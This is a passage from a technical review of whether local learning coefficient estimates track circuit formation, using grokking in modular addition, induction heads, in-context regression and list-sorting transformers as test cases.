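For a frequency k, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, and does the same for b. It then multiplies these values and combines the products using the identities

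cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With p = 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2. When k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The table gives the scores for frequencies k = 1 and k = 2.

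| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

In the example, one frequency is enough to give the right answer, by a margin of 0.38. A second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so different wrong answers score close to the right one, and the margin grows to 1.60. For p = 113, a single frequency would give a margin of only 0.0015, whichever one the network used. The transformer used five frequencies.

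The ablations support this account unusually well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the cosine and sine of each frequency out of the MLP block, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that guesses uniformly among the 113 answers.

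### Dating the circuit

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. They used both measures, along with the size of the weights, to divide training into three phases.

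| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Level | Drops suddenly | Falls sharply |

The test loss drops only during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

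If the LLC responds to the circuit forming, it should change during the 8,000 epochs when the test loss is flat. If it changes only when the test loss drops, it more likely reflects the removal of memorised answers. However, the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving then.

Nobody could have computed either measure during this run, though, because both depend on which five frequencies the network would end up using.

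### Clocks and pizzas

Attention helps the transformer multiply the values for a and b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, both for p = 59. The ordinary one used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other averaged the two points on the circle and worked from the midpoint. They call this the pizza, because the network has to determine which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. Its scores are

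|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.90 for 5 + 4 when p = 7 and k = 1. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, it is only 0.22 because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. Unlike an ideal clock's confidence, a pizza network's therefore depends on the difference between its inputs.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula 75 per cent. That circle alone gave 33 per cent accuracy, and three circles together gave 91 per cent, because each worked on inputs where another was weak. They found sharp transitions from one algorithm to the other in networks between the two architectures, and some networks used neither algorithm.

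*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Even if this is right, the two versions use different operations and may constrain the weights differently. A difference in LLC between two networks that both add perfectly would therefore not by itself show a measurement error, and researchers need to check which version each network has learned.

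*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reverse-engineers two-layer networks without attention, from early training to the finished model, so a reference also exists for these networks. If the hidden neurons square their inputs, they can do the multiplication themselves, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

### The first LLC measurements

A team at a hackathon in Melbourne ran the first LLC test on this task in October 2023 and posted the results online. They trained single-layer networks for primes up to 53 and averaged the LLC estimate over five runs for each prime. The average grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p. Their theory gave a minimum LLC of 4p for one circuit, and they suggested that the trained networks might need at least two.

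The gap between theory and measurement may be larger. Their introduction defines the coefficient as the full effective number of parameters, which is twice the λ of the volume law. If the predicted 4p follows that definition but the code returned λ, as the standard estimator does, the prediction should have been 2p and the estimate was four times too high, although the growth would still be linear.

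Counting weights would also predict linear growth, so the team's comparison with memorisation is more informative. They trained the same kind of network on a table of random answers, where there was no rule to find. Up to p = 25, the estimate was close to 0.8p² plus a constant, where 0.8p² is the number of training examples, since they trained on 80 per cent of the table. At p = 25, ignoring the constant, the two formulas give 200 for a network that adds and 500 for one that memorises, a difference that counting weights cannot explain.

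The exact match with the number of examples is less convincing. The random operation was commutative, so a ∘ b and b ∘ a had the same answer. If both orders counted as separate examples, the network had far fewer than 0.8p² independent facts to memorise. The quadratic fit also worsened above p = 25, where the networks fitted their data less well. The comparison also uses two different datasets, while explaining grokking requires comparing the LLCs of two solutions to the same dataset.

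The team also counted the circles in the finished networks, where each circle corresponds to one frequency. At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circles, yet the LLC estimates were within about 10 per cent of each other. The team's explanation resembles the loss a²b², which has the same LLC at the centre of the cross as along either arm. If each circle could solve the task alone, the perfect solutions for different circles would form sets that cross, and having several circles would not raise the LLC. The team acknowledges that this is too simple, because a network with several circles has a much lower loss than this explanation predicts. Even so, the LLC estimates did not distinguish a network with four working frequencies from one with seven.

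Finally, they estimated the LLC during training. The estimate closely followed the validation loss, the loss on questions outside the training set, although they computed it from training data alone. They got their best results after adjusting the temperature and preventing the sampler from moving along the gradient. The second change makes sense because a slope distorts the estimate when the network is only partly trained. But they seem to have settled on both changes after comparing results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the settings beforehand.

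### A hundred seeds of a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Their network has a hidden layer of K neurons that square their inputs, and they trained it with a squared-error loss. In the main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024, and they averaged the curves over 100 seeds.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak during the long delay that followed, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, and eventually plateaued. The Hessian trace peaked at about the same time as the LLC but later began to rise again. Cullen and colleagues found a similar relation between the LLC and generalisation for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

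These variations are more persuasive than the number of seeds, because a coincidence is less likely if the fall in the LLC shifts in time whenever generalisation does. An average over seeds can hide runs in which the two happen at different times.

The absolute values of the estimates mean little, because they varied by orders of magnitude for the same trained network when Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and localization strength. They therefore kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. Their main settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 5. At these settings, by the quadratic formula for the estimator, a direction needs a curvature well above γ/nβ, or about 0.17, to contribute its full ½.

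### Formulas that predict the wrong order

Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as the predicted move from memorising to generalising. They also derive a formula for each solution. For the generalising one, they count the independent directions in which a network's weights can change its output. Each hidden neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Because the neuron squares its input, doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the output unchanged, so each neuron has 3p − 1 directions. If all of them are independent and affect the loss, each contributes ½ to the learning coefficient.

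For the memorising solution, they assume that training changes only the output weights and leaves the input weights at their random starting values. Each neuron then has at most p directions that matter.

| Solution | Weights that can move | LLC | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Output layer only | At most ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising | Both layers | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

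These numbers imply that the LLC triples when the network generalises, whereas the account requires it to fall. The upper limit is also the right value to use for memorising. The squares of 1,024 random inputs are almost certainly linearly independent across the 2,809 possible questions, so all the output weights count.

One possible resolution is that the generalising network does not use all its neurons. Cullen and colleagues note that if the network is equivalent to one with fewer distinct neurons, that smaller number should replace K. The LLC would fall below 27,136 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons, about a third, were active.

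But this substitution assumes that unused neurons add nothing to the LLC, and in the full network they do. If a neuron's output weights are all zero, changing any of these p weights alters the output, so together they add p/2 to the LLC unless other neurons can cancel the change. If the input weights are zero instead, the output grows with their square and the loss with their fourth power. Each of the 2p input weights then adds about ¼, which again gives p/2. By this rough count, a network with 343 active and 681 unused neurons has an LLC of about 45,000. The total stays above ½pK for any number of active neurons, so a smaller effective width cannot restore the expected order.

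A better explanation is that the memorising formula assumes a frozen first layer. The sampler moves the weights in both layers, so the LLC estimate is for a less restricted network than the formula describes. The two solutions must also be minima of the same loss. Both can be minima of the training loss, but a memorising network is not a minimum of the loss over all questions, because it answers most unseen questions wrongly.

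The training loss limits how large the LLC can be. The training set has about 1,124 questions with 53 outputs each, which gives about 59,600 numbers to fit. At a perfect solution where no sets of solutions cross, the data can constrain at most that many directions, so the LLC is at most half that number, or about 29,800. The network has 162,816 weights, enough for a typical memorising solution to reach this limit. A Fourier solution could have the same LLC or a lower one, depending on how much its regular structure makes the outputs change together. The theory therefore allows the LLC to fall, but the two published formulas don't predict that it will.

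The generalising formula gives too high a value even for the full set of questions, whose 53³ = 148,877 outputs limit the LLC at a generalising solution to about 74,400. The formula assumes that the data determine every coefficient of the quadratic function the network computes. But each input contains exactly one a and one b, so some coefficients affect the output only in combination with others. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a generic reference value and warn that trained networks may have a lower LLC.

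Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, do obtain the expected order, with values of p²/2 for memorising and p/2 for generalising (about 4,700 and 49 for p = 97). However, these values come from a simplified model that stores its answer as a p × p table of Fourier coefficients, and each value is half the number of non-zero entries in the table. The training rule removes small entries, so the model becomes simpler by design. Zhang and colleagues call the count a proxy for the LLC and present the model as a source of hypotheses about real networks.

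### The dispute over width

The two experimental studies disagree about what happens in wider networks. The hackathon team varied the number of weights by more than a factor of three and found only slightly higher estimates in larger networks. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate was proportional to the width. They conclude that a wide network is not a small solution with redundant neurons added, although the hackathon result is roughly what such a network would produce.

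If the LLC depends only on the algorithm, networks that add in the same way should have similar LLCs. If it grows with width, it also depends on how the network distributes the algorithm over its neurons. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons each had most of their activity explained by a single frequency, so a circuit can spread over most of the available width.

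The loss function may explain much of the disagreement. Squared error penalises a deviation of a given size by the same amount however accurate the network is, so it constrains all the neurons that contribute to an output. The hackathon team appears to have used cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers. Once a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the curvature of that loss with respect to the answer's score is only about 0.001. A sampler with ordinary settings can then move the weights in many directions with little effect on the loss, and additional neurons may add little to the estimate.

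The architectures differ too. The hackathon networks had learned embeddings, while Cullen and colleagues fed each pair directly to neurons that squared their inputs. These choices could affect how many neurons take part in the circuit.

Unfinished training could also have affected the measurements. The hackathon team trained for relatively few steps at a high learning rate, and their networks ended with a higher loss for primes above 50. Cullen and colleagues trained for up to 100,000 epochs but with weak weight decay, which may let redundant neurons persist for a long time. However, the LLC had plateaued in their main experiment, so unfinished training is a less likely reason for its dependence on width there.

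The sampler is another possible cause. When most directions are shallower than the threshold of 0.17, the quadratic formula makes the estimate roughly proportional to the total curvature, which can grow with width even if the true LLC doesn't. Late in training, however, the estimate and the Hessian trace move in opposite directions, which suggests that this effect is not the whole explanation. At p = 53, with 40 per cent of the questions in the training set, ½K(3p − 1) exceeds the limit set by the training data once K is above about 377, so it cannot be the true LLC at larger widths. If the estimate keeps growing in proportion to width beyond that point, its growth cannot confirm the formula.

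Training one architecture at several widths with both losses would show how much the loss matters. Repeating the estimates at several values of nβ would test the sampler. Until someone runs both experiments, comparisons of LLCs across widths are hard to interpret, even if the networks have all learned modular addition perfectly.

### Circuit, generalisation or cleanup

Within a single network, the estimate clearly follows generalisation, but it is much less clear that it follows the circuit's formation. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit forms while the test loss is flat, whereas both LLC studies report a curve that resembles the validation loss. This suggests that the cleanup is the main cause of the fall in the estimate. However, these results come from different architectures, and both LLC studies compared the estimate with loss and accuracy, not with the restricted or excluded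 loss. The most direct test of timing is to plot the estimate, the restricted loss and the excluded loss for the same run.

The estimate's rise before its peak might still reflect the circuit. A network that is building a Fourier solution while it keeps its memorised answers could have more constrained weights than one with either alone. But the estimate can also rise because the network is approaching a minimum of the training loss, so we cannot attribute the rise to the circuit without also tracking a progress measure.

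An LLC estimated from training data can follow performance on other questions because both depend on the same weights, and removing memorised answers changes how sensitive the training loss is to those weights. In a small replication posted on a forum, the overall size of the weights followed nearly the same curve as the LLC. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated, without using the LLC, how many separate features a network's activations represent, and found that this number dropped sharply when the network began to generalise.

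Networks that learn the same features without grokking can help separate these explanations. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, changing only the size of the initial weights. Networks with small initial weights learned steadily, and those with larger ones grokked. They then measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a few Fourier components. The measure is ½ for a neuron that uses one sine and one cosine equally. It averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others, so both had learned a similar Fourier representation.

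The networks differed in how many weights they needed. In some of the steady runs, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove far more weights before accuracy suffered. They also estimated every network's LLC with the hackathon team's code and found no relation between the LLC and how many weights they could remove. That is surprising if a low LLC means that many weights are redundant. But pruning sets many weights to zero at once, which can take the network far from its trained parameters, while the LLC describes only small changes around them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the LLC to predict how far a network can be pruned than against using it to detect a circuit.

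The same pairs of networks could be used for a better test. If the LLC depends mainly on the finished circuit, grokked and steadily trained networks of the same width should end with similar values. If the peak comes from memorised answers, it should be small or absent in networks that never go through a long memorising phase. Cullen and colleagues found some support for the second prediction. With higher learning rates, the gap between training and validation accuracy was smaller on average over training, and the LLC peak was lower. But large steps also make it harder for a network to settle in steep regions, so the learning rate could have lowered the peak directly.

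The opposite control is a network that has the features but does not generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks keep most of the phase relations needed for modular addition even when too many training labels are wrong for the networks to generalise. It concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already present. If the LLC of such a network fell as the phase relations formed, that would be good evidence that the LLC responds to the circuit. If the LLC stayed high, its fall in ordinary grokking would more likely come from the loss of memorised answers.

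## Testing on induction heads with one coefficient for the whole model

Unlike a modular addition network, which learns a single task, a language model learns many things at once, and its induction circuit involves only a few attention heads. This circuit is one of the best understood in small language models, so it can be used to test whether one LLC estimate for the whole network still changes when one mechanism among many forms.

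### How the circuit works

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits the surname "Dursley" into D, urs and ley. When the name appears again in a text, the model should predict ley after reading D and urs. The earlier occurrence helps with this prediction far more than general knowledge of English spelling does.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The position of the first ley therefore also records that urs came before it. At the second urs, an induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend to the first ley, and raises the probability that ley comes next. In general, the circuit completes [A][B] … [A] with [B].

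*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, B's position shares no information with the second A. The later head can match them only after an earlier layer has copied A's identity to B's position.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper, calculates the previous-token and prefix-matching scores on random tokens. The previous-token score is the average attention that a head at the last position gives to the token before it, taken over 10,000 generated sequences. For the prefix-matching score, [A][B] is placed in the first half of a random sequence and another [A] in the second half, and the score measures how strongly a head at the second [A] attends to the earlier occurrence. The in-context learning score uses real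 text. It compares the loss late in a text with the loss early in it, and becomes more negative as the model makes better use of the earlier text. This score measures behaviour, so it could fall for reasons other than induction heads.

They describe the prefix-matching score as attention to the first A, which is probably a slip. An induction head has to attend to the B that follows, because the model reads from left to right and the position of the first A cannot contain information about B. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) defines its second-layer measure this way, as attention to positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token, and separately tracks the first layer's attention to the previous position.

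### Five stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks, because earlier researchers had found induction heads in models of this design. It has 3.36 million parameters, and they trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Two heads in each layer came to form the induction circuit. These four heads hold about 4 per cent of the parameters, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back hold about three quarters.

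The estimate at each checkpoint used 20 sampling chains of 200 steps, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. By the quadratic formula for the estimator, a direction contributes its full ½ only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ, which is about 4.6. Shallow directions therefore add little to the estimate, which may be why it rose by only about 58 over all of training.

The boundaries between training stages are the points where the smoothed LLC curve, plotted against the logarithm of the training step, has a slope of zero or nearly zero. At a peak or a trough the slope crosses zero, so the boundary is clear. When the curve only levels off between two rises, as it does at steps 900 and 17,000, the slope may never reach zero, and the boundary depends on how small a slope counts as flat.

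| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change identified |

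In the first stage, the model learned pairs such as "ab" followed by "out". Its predictions were closest to the pair frequencies in the training data at about step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. Cross-entropy is also the measure used for the model's loss.

After that, the model began to use the order of tokens. It has a learned vector, called a positional embedding, for each position in the text. Setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it more and more afterwards. Using position, the model could learn sequences such as L, in, ux. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a follow-up by George Wang and colleagues that estimates the LLC of individual heads, adds that in this stage the model also learned patterns with gaps.

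The previous-token and prefix-matching scores rose in the next two stages, and the in-context learning score fell as prefix matching rose. The model now predicted the later tokens of "Dursley" better once the name had appeared in the text.

### Where the curve and the circuit disagree

The parts of the circuit began to connect long before these scores changed. Hoogland and colleagues found that the composition scores of the future induction heads began to grow near step 900, about 5,600 steps before the boundary where the previous-token heads appear. The LLC was rising then, but the model was also learning common token sequences, so the rise cannot be attributed to the circuit.

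However, the future induction heads also formed early connections with other first-layer heads, which they later lost. Some first-layer heads had also begun to attend slightly more to the previous token during this stage. The model may have first built general machinery for combining nearby tokens and later turned part of it into an induction circuit. If so, the circuit has no single starting point to compare with changes in the LLC.

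Most of the change in the LLC has little to do with induction. About 85 per cent of its net rise came before step 6,500, and the two stages in which the induction circuit formed added only 12 per cent. Someone looking for the largest changes in the curve would find the model learning common token sequences and could easily overlook the circuit.

The estimate also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, although the loss was improving and a new component was forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may come from interactions between heads, but they leave the question open.

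The fall might reflect a steeper loss rather than a simpler network. Away from a minimum, a slope in the loss lowers the estimate. With these sampler settings, Cai's formula for a linear loss gives a reduction of about 4.7 times the squared length of the gradient. An increase in that length from near zero to about 0.6 would be enough to produce the whole fall of 1.57, though the length would have to grow somewhat more if the loss also curves in that direction. A network that has just begun to learn a new ability may well be on a steeper part of the loss landscape, so the fall would coincide with the circuit's appearance even if the network had not become simpler. Measuring the gradient at these checkpoints would show whether this explanation is right.

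After step 17,000, the loss fell by 0.34, nearly as much as it did while the induction heads formed. But the LLC rose by only 1.77, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the network. The model may have made many small improvements that they could not distinguish with the LLC or their scores. The LLC estimates were also noisy late in training, so the researchers drew no conclusions from smaller bends in that part of the curve.

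### Other seeds and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different starting weights and batch orders. The LLC curve showed the same first four stages in all five seeds, so the fall after step 6,500 is unlikely to be sampling noise, even though it is small. In three of the five, the last stage split in two. But they report only the loss and the LLC for these runs, not the induction scores, so the evidence that the curve matches the circuit comes from a single run.

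As a control, Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model, which cannot form an induction circuit. Its early development closely matched the two-layer model's. At step 900, its predictions were also closest to the pair frequencies, and it began to use positions and learn longer sequences.

Its LLC curve was different, though, because the estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, which made step 900 the second boundary instead of the first. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely, but they point out that it precedes a bump in the loss, as the fall in the two-layer model does. Such a fall can therefore occur without an induction circuit, so the fall in the two-layer model is weaker evidence of the circuit than it would be without this comparison.

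Hoogland and colleagues could also have used the control to test whether the rise between steps 8,500 and 17,000 disappears without induction heads, but they compared only the early stages. They also used a localization strength of 300 for the one-layer model and 100 for the two-layer model, so the sizes of the changes in the two curves are not directly comparable.

### How much the matches prove

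Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes only after they had set the boundaries, but two things limit the risk of an accidental match. First, they took the prefix-matching score from 2022 work on induction heads by Catherine Olsson and colleagues and modelled the in-context learning score on the same work, so they did not invent these measures to fit the curve. Second, the stage from step 6,500 to step 8,500 is short. On a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 50,000, it takes up about 4 per cent of the run, while the stage before it takes up 32 per cent. The previous-token score began to rise within this short stage, which makes this the most informative match in the experiment.

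Even this match depends on how one defines the start of a gradual rise. Dating the circuit from the first connections between its heads instead puts its start near a different boundary. A stricter test would fix the score and the threshold using the first run, then apply them to the other four seeds.

Even a match there would not show that degeneracy causes the circuit to form, and Hoogland and colleagues leave that question open. Their position has become more cautious. The forum post that accompanied the paper in 2024, *stagewise development in neural networks*, described "discrete, interpretable developmental stages" that researchers could discover in any model by probing the loss landscape. The journal version no longer has "drives" in its title, and it describes the evidence as suggestive and the stages as approximate.

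Induction heads are also the kind of large change that the researchers expect to affect the LLC, because these heads improve predictions across ordinary text. A rarely used circuit of the same size would have much less effect on the average loss, and probably on the LLC too. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a whole-model estimate to reveal a dangerous but rarely used ability.

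### A transformer that learns regression

Hoogland and colleagues applied the same method to a transformer with about 52,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples. Each prompt contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y is the dot product of x with a hidden list of weights, plus noise. The weights are different in every prompt, so the model must infer them from the earlier pairs. No one has written down the model's full algorithm the way Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, so the LLC can be compared only with the model's behaviour and with particular groups of parameters.

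The estimate rose by 21 in the first 1,000 steps, while the model learned to answer zero, the best guess if one ignores the examples. By step 40,000, the estimate had risen by another 149 and the model had learned to use the examples. By step 320,000, the estimate had fallen by 56, about a third of the earlier rise, although the loss continued to improve slightly. All five seeds went through the same stages with little variation, whereas curvature statistics showed only one of the four boundaries.

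Hoogland and colleagues link the late fall in the LLC to the model's normalization layers. Each of these layers rescales the activations, then multiplies each of their 64 dimensions by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. During the fall, most of the weights in the final normalization layer shrank to zero, so the model's output depended on only a few dimensions. If a dimension's weight and bias are both zero, the next layer's parameters that multiply it have no effect on the output and contribute nothing to the LLC. The weights shrank even though training used no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large weights was not the cause.

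The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The normalization weights have to be exactly zero for the LLC itself to fall, and it is unclear how close to zero they must be for the estimate to fall. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the collapse accounts for part of the fall. The collapse could also happen without changing what the network computes, because a model can stop using some dimensions and still give the same answers. But this model became worse at handling unusually large inputs while it improved on typical ones, so the fall coincided with a change in behaviour, whether or not the collapsing weights caused it.

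The curve's stage boundaries also don't mark every change in the model. At about step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a prompt to refine its answer. Its performance on very large inputs changed direction at about steps 4,000 and 23,000. Both steps are well inside the long stage from step 1,000 to step 40,000.

### Transformers that sort lists

A sorting network is a better reference because we can read its algorithm from its weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) trained one-layer transformers to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. A head attends most strongly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, then copies it to the output. Given the list 8, 3, 5, a model that has just written 3 attends to 5 and writes 5 next.

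In the main model, which has two heads, the LLC rose quickly during the first hundred steps as the model learned to sort. It then levelled off while both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only its own ranges, and the LLC fell. When the model was trained without weight decay, the heads still divided the numbers and the LLC still fell.

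Two variations support linking the fall in the LLC specifically to the heads dividing the numbers among themselves. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model on answers with some neighbouring numbers swapped, the heads never divided the numbers this way and the LLC never fell. In a model without normalization layers, the combined rank of the heads' matrices, a cruder measure of complexity, dropped early in training, when the model was only 20 per cent accurate. The LLC fell later, as the heads divided the numbers.

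Other variations of the model count against the idea that the LLC falls because heads divide the numbers among themselves. A model with a single head cannot do this, but its LLC also fell slightly. In a model with three heads, one head switched at around step 5,900 from copying numbers to suppressing the copies made by the others, with no corresponding change in the LLC. In a model with about 200 possible numbers, one head eventually extended its range to all of them, again without a fall in the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals chose the sampler settings separately for each model, so the estimate may have been less sensitive in some models than in others. They tested the main model with three seeds and did not check systematically whether the other results depend on the seed.

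They also drew the boundaries between stages by eye, using the circuits as well as the LLC and the loss, so the stages are not independent evidence. They note that boundaries placed only at peaks and troughs would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap. The plateau method that Hoogland and colleagues used might detect the flat stretch, but would mark it as a boundary between stages. Treating a plateau as a boundary fits the theory, in which the network stays near one solution during a plateau. Researchers should therefore examine the network at the plateaus as well as between them.

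The fall in the learning coefficient in the sorting models is hard to explain with the leading terms of the free energy formula. The loss fell at the same time, and a solution with both a lower loss and a lower coefficient should be favored from the start. The same problem arises for the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and for the regression model between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that such transitions may come from differences between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training.

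*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In its experiments, all the heads first focused on the most important positions in the text and later specialised in different patterns. This held across different optimizers, initial weights and amounts of data. Its analysis of a simplified model attributes this to the heads starting out nearly alike. They learn the dominant pattern together until one starts to learn another and the rest compensate. If the same happens in the sorting models, the heads overlap at first because they receive similar gradients, and the later fall in the LLC results from their specialisation rather than driving it.

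## Testing single attention heads

The estimated LLC of the two-layer language model fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but a single estimate for the whole network cannot show which part caused the drop. Some heads may have become more constrained while others became less so, and the estimate would show only the net change. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the coefficient of each head separately in the same model.

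### Restricting the coefficient to one component

Call the weights of the chosen component v and all the other weights u. The weight-refined LLC keeps u at its trained values and treats the loss as a function of v alone. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby values of v whose loss exceeds the trained model's by less than ε, the coefficient is

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

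This is the exponent from the volume law again, since halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). The coefficient is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted excess loss is halved. A head with a λ of 10 needs 10 more bits.

A data-refined LLC is measured on a distribution other than the training distribution, such as computer code. Combining the two refinements gives the coefficient of one head on code.

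The estimator needs only small changes. At each SGLD step, the sampler discards every part of the update that would move u, including the noise. It computes both the gradients and the average loss on the chosen data. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, with four chains of 200 steps. They discarded no early steps, but this probably matters little, because with γ this large the chain spreads out almost fully within about 20 steps.

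The coefficients of the parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², each parameter has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is held fixed, but the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, so the sum is too large. For the loss a²b² at a = b = 0, the sum is too small. If b is held at zero, the loss stays at zero for any value of a, and the same is true with a and b swapped, so each parameter has a coefficient of 0 although the pair has 1/2. A component measured alone can therefore look free when it is constrained only in combination with another.

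Changing the data can also lower the estimate. Weights near a minimum of the training loss may not be near a minimum of the loss on code, and if the loss on code slopes at those weights, the slope lowers the estimate.

### Sixteen heads and their curves

Wang and colleagues first classified the heads without using the LLC, so that they had something to compare the estimates with. They ablated a head, searched 100,000 samples of training text, and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program checked whether each token completed an induction pattern, a bracket pattern or a common sequence, and they labelled the head by the pattern that most of these tokens completed. They counted quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" as brackets. They used attention scores to identify the previous-token and induction heads, and one further head that attended almost entirely to the current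 token.

They called all the remaining heads multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1. Both numbers start from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Type | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | – |
| Current-token | 0:5 | – |
| Induction | – | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
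| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

The heads' estimated coefficients followed similar curves at first, then diverged during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads within each layer using K-means, which divides curves into a chosen number of clusters so that each curve is as close as possible to its cluster's average. For each head, they combined its curve on the Pile, the text collection the training data came from, with its curve on code from GitHub.

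Sorting the eight second-layer heads into two clusters separated the two induction heads from the other six. With four clusters, the two bracket heads also formed a pair. Randomly dividing eight heads into four pairs would produce both of these pairs with probability 1 in 35. In the first layer, three clusters matched the previous-token, current-token and multigram types exactly.

These matches are somewhat weaker than they look, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. Two of the other three algorithms they tried, also with three clusters, grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads instead. In the second layer, using four clusters also separated heads 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4, although the ablations showed no obvious difference between those pairs.

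The final coefficients in the second layer also fit the head types, with low values for induction and bracket heads and high values for multigram heads, which memorise many common sequences. Among the multigram heads, the coefficient correlated with the number of different sequences found in the ablation search. These results make sense if the coefficient measures information, since one rule can cover every induction pattern but a list of phrases needs an entry for each phrase. However, ranking the heads by one kind of ablation gave a similar order, so a low coefficient might partly reflect a smaller effect on the average loss rather than a simpler algorithm.

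### Two induction heads that form at different times

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, allow a more precise test of timing. On GitHub code, the coefficient of 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. If the coefficient peaks when a head finishes forming, 1:7 should have started to work first.

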